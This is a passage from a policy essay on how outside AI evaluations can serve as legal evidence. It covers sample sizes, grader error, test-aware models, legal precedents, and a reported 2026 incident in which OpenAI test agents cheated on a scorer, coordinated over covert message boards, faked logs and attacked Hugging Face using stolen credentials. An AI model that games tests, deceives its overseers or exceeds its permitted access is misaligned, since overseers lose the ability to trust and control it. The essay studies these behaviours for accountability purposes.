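Industry's response to SB 813 also gives the argument only limited support. By January 2026, the bill no longer contained the presumption. TechNet, a trade group, then complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Yet TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the version with the strongest shield. This suggests that legislators could have given up injured people's rights without winning the companies over. It doesn't show that the shield was worthless to companies, because the groups' other objections included vague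 standards and too small a role for industry.

### The argument that it shields negligence

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) argues against the original liability shield. In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since ignorance would make intent harder to prove.

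Lawyers who represent consumers, and who earn money from suing companies, told the committee that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards. They are right, and courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most tugs had none. AI standards could also lag behind available precautions, and a shield from liability would leave the people harmed by that lag to bear their own losses.

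The enacted SB 813 stays close to this ordinary rule. It treats "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a standard identified under the law as relevant, but doesn't mention the audit's result. A company that failed an audit could try to cite it as evidence of care. A judge would probably let the injured person show the result, but the legislature should have written that into the law. The clause may also have little effect for some time. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed the state's duty to develop safety standards, and the responsible agency has until 2028 to set criteria for IVOs.

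Legislators can reward cooperation without limiting injured people's right to sue. Under a policy from 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives part of its fines for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and correct it promptly. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule, and neighbours can still sue over the damage. An AI regulator could likewise reduce its fines for a company that quickly fixed what an evaluator found.

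### Should good and bad findings count equally?

An adverse finding is better evidence of a fault than a favourable finding is of its absence. If an evaluator gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice and others can repeat the result, they have shown that it can do so, but an evaluator who gets no dangerous advice may have missed a conversation that would produce it. This difference largely disappears when the question is how often a fault occurs. Failure rates of 52% and 2% would be equally informative if they came from equally good tests.

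The weight of a finding also depends on the evaluator's interests. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories often reported illegal pollution as legal. A favourable report from an evaluator the company chose deserves some suspicion, but an unfavourable one is more believable because the evaluator had a reason not to write it. The opposite is true of reports from a campaign group that wants the product banned.

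Fairness is another reason to treat the two differently. The company can usually give the evaluator information and respond to the report, while the teenager's family had no part in the evaluation. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let shareholders use an earlier court's finding against a company that had already had a full chance to contest it. But the Court also said that a judgment can't bind someone who never had an opportunity to be heard. The same concern applies here, even though an evaluation isn't a judgment and a rebuttable presumption doesn't bind anyone completely.

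Ohio's bill gives favourable findings much more weight than unfavourable ones. A verification creates a presumption against the injured person, but the company faces no presumption if it is refused one. A company could apply to three independent verification organisations (IVOs), fail twice and rely on the third's verification. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and a system that allowed this would be an example.

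In court, the fairest rule is to admit adverse and favourable findings on the same terms, including failed attempts at verification, and to let each side question the authors. Neither kind should create a presumption in an injury case while the methods are this unsettled. Before a case begins, the two can have different effects. A serious adverse finding should oblige the regulator to respond by a fixed date, because people may be in danger in the meantime. A favourable finding could lower the company's priority for inspection until it next significantly changes the product.

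## What must a finding show to stand up in a proceeding?

Access gives an evaluator the chance to run a good test, but an evaluator could spend six weeks inside an AI company and still leave with nothing that a regulator can use. Companies had promised access, and in September 2026 Brookings asked how to ensure that it would produce useful results.

If an evaluator sends a regulator 40 alarming conversations with a medical chatbot, the company's lawyers will ask how many harmless conversations the evaluator left out, which version of the product gave the answers, who decided that those answers were wrong, and which law they broke. If the evaluator can't say, the conversations may still justify opening an investigation, but they don't show how often the product fails, and a federal judge applying Rule 702 might exclude an expert who relied on them.

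### A claim that matches a legal duty

A court can rule on the claim that a chatbot is "unsafe" only once the claim is connected to a legal duty, and that duty determines what the evaluator has to measure. If a company promises that its companion chatbot always gives a crisis number to a user who mentions suicide, one repeatable failure shows that the promise is false. If the company instead claims a failure rate of 0.5%, one failure shows almost nothing, so the evaluator has to estimate the rate. If the duty is to take reasonable care, the regulator also needs to know what the company knew and what precautions it could have taken.

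Statutes rarely tell evaluators how to connect a finding to a legal requirement. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

A sound test does not justify every claim people base on it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Lin and colleagues describe the same mistake with self-driving cars. California made companies report how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving. A company testing on quiet roads could report fewer disengagements than one testing in a city centre, even if its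 cars were no better.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret such data. It would list the ability being evaluated, the outcome counted, how many chances the system had to fail, the conditions of use, how the data were produced, and what the system is being compared with. In an enforcement case, the evaluator should add the legal duty at the top.

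### One system and a full record of it

A company can change a product without telling anyone. If an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts over three weeks and the company rewrites the system instructions halfway through, the results cover two versions of the product. The company can then argue that the fault was in the version it no longer offers. The best remedy is for the company to keep an unchanged copy of the whole product until any dispute is over. Without such a copy, an evaluator can send the same 20 control prompts every day. A sudden shift in the answers suggests an update, although a small change could go unnoticed.

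Tests before release have a similar weakness. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit each model to outside auditors at least a week before launch, but acknowledges that it is hard to verify that the released version closely matches the one the auditors tested.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged product can answer the same question safely one day and dangerously the next. An evaluator can sometimes turn the randomness down, but then the test no longer reflects what customers get. It is better to ask each question several times and report how often the answer was wrong.

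El Filali and Bedar warn that details as small as spacing can shift a model's score considerably. For agents, the record must also include the files and tools available at the start. If a scoring program looks for a file in a folder that the task never mentioned, the test measures how well the agent guesses where to put the file.

A strong result can also come from a version of a system that is not on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated corporate network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the attempts were independent, that is good evidence of a success rate above roughly 78% under the test conditions. But the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The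 result is therefore serious evidence about what the model can do, but poor evidence that the public version would break into a real company's network. Readers can make that distinction only because the test conditions were recorded.

For a test of a medical chatbot, the evaluator should keep at least the following:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | The duty or promise, and the result that would count as a breach |
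| System | Product and model version, system instructions if available, filters, and any known changes |
| Settings | Type of account, country, user's age, memory, tools and randomness |
| Prompts | Exact wording, where each came from, how the evaluator chose them, and any that the evaluator dropped |
| Answers | Every answer with its date and time, including refusals and errors |
| Scoring | Written rules, each scorer's decision, and the version and instructions of any automated grader |
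| Analysis | Planned number of tries, when testing would stop, other tests run, and how the evaluator calculated uncertainty |
| Custody | Who held the files, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes |

### How many tries are enough?

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every 1,000 on average. The chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is 0.999ⁿ. An evaluator therefore needs 2,995 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One who stopped at 1,000 would miss the fault 37% of the time.

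By the same arithmetic, if an evaluator sees no failures in 3,000 tries, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because a product that failed that often would still pass the test 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of tries approximates this bound well. For a product with a million conversations a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 dangerous answers daily, so the evaluator should report the bound, not just "no failures found". Lin and colleagues note that because severe crashes are rare, self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate differences in them.

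Suppose a company claims a failure rate of 0.5%, and an evaluator finds 12 failures in 1,000 tries. If the claim were true, the evaluator would expect about five failures, and would see 12 or more in about one test in 200. The evaluator's best estimate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%, which just excludes the claimed rate.

Using such a test as Cen and Alur suggest requires deciding how much risk of a false accusation to tolerate. With a tolerance of 5%, ten failures in 1,000 would reject the company's claim and nine would not. A regulator who used that tolerance on 100 companies, all with true failure rates of exactly 0.5%, would wrongly accuse about three of them rather than five, because failures come in whole numbers and a cutoff of nine would exceed the tolerance. The legislature or regulator should choose the tolerance before the test, since anyone who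 has seen the results can choose one that gives the outcome they want.

If the company is right, the chance of getting such a result is one in 200. A lawyer who presented this as the chance that the company is right would badly overstate the case.

### What breaks these figures

Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. Suppose the evaluator's 1,000 prompts describe 50 patients in 20 different wordings each, and all 12 failures involve the same patient. The evaluator has found one patient the chatbot handles badly, not 12 separate faults. If each patient counts as one try, a product with a 0.5% failure rate would fail on at least one of the 50 about 22% of the time, so the failures are only weak evidence against the company. The 960 answers in the ChatGPT Health study also came from only 60 cases, which any estimate of uncertainty must take into account. Even with no failures,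 60 independent cases would leave an upper bound of nearly 5% on the failure rate, however often the evaluator repeated them.

Tries can also fail to be independent when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that cheating spread between them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A thousand agents that can read each other's work therefore can't be counted as a thousand independent tries. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it, so a low rate measured in single agents may not hold for a product that uses teams of them.

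Prompts that don't match real use can also lead an evaluator to the wrong conclusion, even if the evaluator counts failures correctly. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's real conversations are difficult, and it fails in 6% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.49%, so the company's claim of 0.5% is true. But if one in six of the evaluator's prompts is difficult, the same chatbot will fail about 1.2% of the time. To compare the two figures, the evaluator has to weight the results by how often each kind of conversation occurs. That usually requires records from the company, so access does help to produce evidence here. Cen and Alur argue that information about a model also helps an auditor justify the assumptions behind a test.

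Evaluators can also get a striking result by chance if they run enough tests. Suppose an evaluator runs the 1,000-prompt test on each of 20 medical subjects, and the true failure rate is 0.5% in all of them. There is about a 10% chance that at least one subject will show 12 or more failures. Reporting only that subject would be misleading. An evaluator who suspects a fault after a broad search should test for it again with new prompts.

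### Who decides that an answer is wrong?

For medical advice, two or more clinicians can score each answer by a written rule, without knowing which company's product gave it. They should record how often they disagree. If they disagree on a third of the answers, a difference of a few percentage points between two products' scores is weak evidence that one is better.

Clinicians can't read millions of conversations, so evaluators often use another AI model to grade them. El Filali and Bedar warn that the results inherit the grader's biases and failings. Even a small error rate can ruin a case. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of good answers as dangerous would produce about ten false failures in 1,000 tries, enough to account for nearly all of the 12 failures in the example. A grader that misses half of the real failures would double the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run of 3,000,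 from 0.1% to 0.2%.

People should therefore check every failure that the grader reports, as well as a random sample of the answers it passed. NIST had people check each case of successful cheating that it reported from its agent tests, but warned that its tool might have missed others. It described its figures as detections by that tool rather than "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". An enforcement report should be equally careful to state the limits of its figures.

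Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) tries to reduce the need for judgment by planting detectable opportunities to cheat in coding tasks, so a program can identify when an agent uses one. This reliably shows whether an agent used a planted cheat, but the agent may find another that nobody planted.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (Brinsa, 2026), which discusses an OpenAI experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, reports that telling a model what a safety test is checking can move its score by 74 points. Running more prompts doesn't solve this problem if they all look like an exam, because even 3,000 of them will only measure precisely how the model behaves in exams.

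Models can also cheat on tests of ability, and a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have a skill it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. An evaluator who wants to prove that a model can hack a network should therefore keep the full record of each attempt, because the final score won't show how the model achieved it.

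Test recognition usually undermines favourable findings more than unfavourable ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice even when it recognises a test, the advice is still dangerous. If it gives safe advice during a test, the regulator can't be sure that it gives patients the same advice. Evaluators can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by basing prompts on real conversations and comparing the results with the company's logs. Cen and Alur list the design of audits that nobody can manipulate, even when evaluators have restricted access, among the field's open problems.

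### Letting the other side repeat the test

A company accused of breaking the law should be able to run the test again. To do that, it needs the test questions, pass marks and scoring rules, which El Filali and Bedar treat as part of the evidence of compliance. It also needs the original answers, since a chatbot may never give exactly the same one twice. The second result doesn't have to match the first exactly. If the evaluator found 12 failures in 1,000 and the company found nine on the same version, the two results would agree quite well.

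If the evaluator publishes the questions, developers can train on them and spoil later tests. The evaluator could give them only to the regulator and to outside experts who agree not to share them with the company's developers. It could also publish half and keep the rest for a new test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. Hiding the questions this way is promising for the test itself, but in a dispute somebody still has to be able to read them and object to them.

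Confidentiality agreements can also block a repeat test. A law that protects an evaluator's right to report findings to a regulator should therefore also protect the right to share the full test materials with the regulator, even when the public sees only a summary.

### Applying the list to Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

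Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

The percentages support the claim that these models behaved very differently in these scenarios, since chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. If a developer advertised that its agent never cheats, a well-documented run in which the agent cheated would contradict the advertisement. A regulator could also reasonably use the tracker to decide which companies to question first.

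These scores are too uncertain to support a precise ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is barely outside that range and is also uncertain. Because the models faced the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario would give a better answer than comparing their averages.

The tracker also does not show that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in 62.8% of its customers' jobs. A test of cheating has to offer a chance to cheat, which many ordinary jobs may not. The average gives each scenario equal weight, but a business may face one scenario every day and never face another. Gray Swan ran each variant five times, which gives more evidence about those variants but little about situations outside the 25 scenarios. A product built on the model may also have different instructions, tools and limits from those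 in the tests.

The tracker does fairly well as a record. Gray Swan dates the measurements on its charts, logs changes, invites people to report errors, and publishes results for each model and environment. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is sensible for future tests, but a company couldn't fully answer an accusation without getting the items in confidence. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

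The largest gap is that no general law forbids an AI agent from "cheating". The percentage alone wouldn't be enough for a regulator, who would have to use the transcript of what the agent did to show that a particular act broke a promise to customers or a rule on data or safety.

### Is the science too immature for legal use?

Critics have good reasons to doubt evaluation results. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that a mature science needs measurements that are consistent and hold outside the test, whereas static benchmarks become much less useful within months. Manheim adds in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a score often has no clear meaning. Whether 90% is excellent or merely good depends on the test, and developers may have tuned the model to do well on it.

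These objections are strong against a law that would punish a company for a low score on a general safety benchmark, but much weaker against a narrow claim, such as how often a chatbot told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to wait. Doctors already agree that these patients need emergency care, so an evaluator needs good cases, an accurate count and a record of which version was tested, but not a general theory of AI safety.

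If tests are too unreliable to show that a product is dangerous, they are also too unreliable to show that it is safe. A rule that excludes outsiders' findings from proceedings for this reason should therefore also stop companies from relying on their own test results in their defence.

Ho and colleagues argue that existing American law on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already provides the mandate and framework for more rigorous evaluation. Their argument answers the claim that governments must wait for a new legal structure, but a legal mandate for evaluation doesn't make a weak test valid.

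The objection is largely right, for now, about the risk of losing control of AI. A worrying result can justify a demand for records or more testing, but a fine should depend on something others can check, such as a safeguard that the company promised and never switched on. Even for everyday harms, a legislature should avoid writing a specific benchmark into law, because developers would train for it and it would soon stop measuring what the legislature cared about. Requirements for recording and repeating tests would last longer and would let a regulator accept a better test without waiting for a new statute.

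## Have outsiders' tests led to enforcement before?

Outsiders' tests have led to lawsuits and fines for decades, though the testers usually had no right of access. Civil-rights groups have sued landlords using evidence from people who pretended to want a flat, and a university team's tests of three ordinary diesel cars led to the case against Volkswagen. AI companies have begun to face similar cases.

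| Case | Who tested | Access | What the finding did | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havens Realty, 1978–82 | A fair-housing group's testers | What any caller gets | Supported a private lawsuit | Testers have no right to sue |
| Volkswagen, 2014–15 | West Virginia University, for a non-profit | Cars on the open market | Prompted the regulators' investigation | Blamed technical problems, then confessed |
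| Facebook housing adverts, 2018–19 | Fair-housing groups | An advertiser's account | Supported a private lawsuit | Settled and changed its tools |
| IntelliVision, 2024 | NIST | Software the company submitted | Supported a federal complaint | Settled |
| Workado, 2025 | Independent testers | Use of the product | Supported a federal complaint | Settled |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site, by agreement | No clear effect on California's lawsuit | Cites the report as proof of openness |

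### Paired testers in housing

In a paired test, two people who differ in race but otherwise match ask about the same home. Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, did this for a fair-housing group in Richmond, Virginia. They alleged that on four days between March and July 1978, Havens Realty told Coleman it had no apartments available but told a white tester that it did. Havens argued that people who never meant to rent had lost nothing and so couldn't sue.

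In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Coleman could sue. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that an available home is unavailable. Coleman had suffered that injury, even if she expected the lie. Willis had heard the truth, so he couldn't sue on the same ground. The group could sue if it showed that Havens had hampered its counselling of people looking for homes.

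Courts also accept fair-housing testers' observations as evidence. In *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), a federal appeals court in Chicago called such evidence "frequently valuable, if not indispensable", because discrimination is hard to prove in other ways. A single pair of visits can mislead, since someone else may have rented the flat between them. Repeating the test helps. The testers' lawyers can also demand the landlord's vacancy records, but only after the testers have found enough to sue and a lawsuit is under way.

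The Supreme Court has since made it harder for people in Coleman's position to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it held that plaintiffs can't sue over a statutory violation unless it caused them concrete harm. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), it didn't decide whether a disabled woman could sue hotels she never planned to visit for leaving accessibility details off their websites, because she had dropped her case. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it called *Havens* "an unusual case" and held that an organisation can't gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

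None of these decisions overruled *Havens*, and none stops a court from hearing a tester's evidence in someone else's case. A state attorney general can sue without being injured, but a non-profit that spends $50,000 on testing a chatbot probably can't sue in federal court because of that expense. A legislature that wanted evaluators to bring their own cases could copy the Fair Housing Act and give every person a right to a truthful answer, though a federal judge might still ask what harm a false answer did.

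### Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, wanted to know how much pollution modern diesel cars produced on real roads. For less than $100,000 it hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. They drove all three on five routes in California, and drove the Passat about 2,400 miles from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

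The engineers published their results in May 2014. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so diesel engines in general weren't at fault. Both Volkswagens had passed the official test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. Starting in May 2015, California tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the update had done little. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results.

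Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after both regulators made clear that they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. Its software recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during tests. On 18 September, sixteen months after the university's report, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars.

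The university's measurements started the case, and the EPA credited them in its notice. But they showed only that two cars polluted too much. The regulators had to repeat the tests, rule out the company's excuses and extend the finding to every car with the same software. They also needed proof of a *defeat device*, the legal term for equipment that weakens pollution controls in normal use. They got that proof from the company by threatening to keep its new car models off the market, a threat that no American AI regulator can make today.

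Access to the engine software might have settled the Volkswagen case sooner. In 2017 a team from Bochum and San Diego reported that they had analysed copies of the software and found the code that detected tests. AI models that detect tests pose the same problem. But California could still test Volkswagen's cars a year later, while an AI company may have replaced the faulty version by then.

### Complaints against companies that sell AI

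In 2018, fair-housing groups extended their long-standing practice of testing for discrimination to software. They set up fictitious housing companies and, without Facebook's permission, placed dozens of adverts on the site that excluded women or families with children. Facebook approved the adverts, and the National Fair Housing Alliance and three local groups described the tests in their lawsuit. Under the settlement of March 2019, Facebook removed age, sex and postcode from the targeting options for housing adverts. It also agreed to let the groups keep testing its advertising system.

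The groups' test adverts showed what an advertiser could choose, but not how Facebook's own algorithms picked the people who saw an advert. Those algorithms were part of the case that the US Justice Department brought against Meta, Facebook's parent, and settled in June 2022. Meta had to build a system to reduce racial and sex disparities in who saw housing adverts, and give an independent reviewer any information needed to check the results. A court would settle disputes about what Meta had to disclose. This is close to mandated access, but Meta accepted it as part of a settlement, four years after the groups' tests.

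The FTC has used outside tests to show that companies advertised their AI falsely. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was 98% accurate. In an April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general writing, little better than a coin toss. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence and to notify its customers. Anyone with the tool and a set of texts of known origin could have run that test and compared the result with the accuracy Workado advertised.

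IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, had claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It had submitted algorithms to NIST, which publishes comparisons of them. The FTC's complaint of December 2024 cited NIST's results, in which IntelliVision's algorithms were not in the top hundred and had error rates that varied between demographic groups. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised. NIST's tests could not have revealed this. Like Workado, IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on how much the outside results proved.

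All of these cases concerned something a customer could observe or a promise a customer could check. The break-in at Hugging Face was different because it began inside OpenAI.

### What METR could examine at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

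OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The agreement of 29 July limited the researchers to seven questions, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

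The agreement excluded other questions that a regulator would care about:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had got into other systems
- whether the incident was part of a pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

The researchers had planned to spend two days on site. They began with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents declined to join. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 records of agents that had used the message board. It also gave them the board's contents and let them question nine of its researchers. Wijk and colleagues traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated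 from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The team could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI told the team that its own staff couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the team couldn't rerun the test without the impossible tasks to see whether the agents would still have cheated.

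Most records were extremely long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model had taken part in the attack, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity by the estimate in Greenblatt's summary for Redwood (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught that mistake but expected they had missed others.

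### What METR reported

METR published the findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In over 7% of the records, agents had also faked some of their recorded actions, although every case the researchers found was a small and obvious experiment.

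OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they said so. They stood by those conclusions, but admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and said this worry had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. The admission is direct evidence that dependence on invitations can influence a report even when the company does not pay the evaluators.

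On the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* should not be called independent because OpenAI had editorial control, and that the law should force companies to accept investigators after serious incidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice provided more data when the first set proved too small. The charge about editing seems overstated, given how much damaging detail OpenAI let through. The complaint about scope is stronger, because the public has to depend largely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for the excluded subjects, such as the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR had neither seen that report before publication nor agreed to check it.

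### Did California rely on the report?

METR's findings didn't prompt the first investigations, because state officials had started before its report came out. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, citing stories from Reuters and Tom's Hardware. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before METR's report.

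California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. The introduction to the complaint doesn't name METR. The state later gives the same totals as METR, about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 attackers, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). This doesn't prove the state took the figures from METR, because OpenAI published its own account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

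The state's central allegations rest on other material. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) describes the suit as resting partly on the attorney general's own investigation. METR probably could not have supplied this part of the case, because its agreement with OpenAI barred it from examining the safeguards.

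According to METR's report, several OpenAI researchers told the team that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This bears on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. It makes the state's case much stronger if managers knew in May, but helps far less if staff worked it out only after July. METR doesn't report when anyone at OpenAI first noticed, but internal messages and monitoring logs would probably show it.

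Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI for such records on 30 September and, by his account, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state also accuses OpenAI of making "self-serving" public comments about the attack (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

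OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also cites, as evidence of its openness, that it "commissioned and published a separate independent report". The report is some evidence of openness, since no law required OpenAI to give outsiders access. But it can't answer the accusation that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because OpenAI had not allowed the researchers to examine that question.

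The state is asking for an injunction, repayment of gains and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, so proof of who relied on the company's safety promises may matter more than a precise count of rogue agents.

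### Where a right of access would have helped

A right of access would have changed little for the housing testers or Workado's critics, because the landlord's lie was itself the violation and anyone could check the accuracy of Workado's detector. Volkswagen's regulators, however, needed to know why the cars behaved differently in the laboratory. Finding out took sixteen months, during which the cars stayed on the road.

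At OpenAI, a legal right of access could have let METR choose its own questions and see the monitoring logs in August, while memories were fresh. It could also have required the company to keep the main model available for controlled tests. But the right alone might not have been enough. California already had the power to subpoena records, and seven weeks later it was still complaining that it had received hardly any. Meta's 2022 settlement addressed that risk by having a court settle disputes over disclosure, which works only if the court decides quickly.

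Successful cases also make outsiders' tests look more effective than they are, because faults that outsiders can't see rarely become cases. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim, but when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own critical systems, there was no outside victim to report it.
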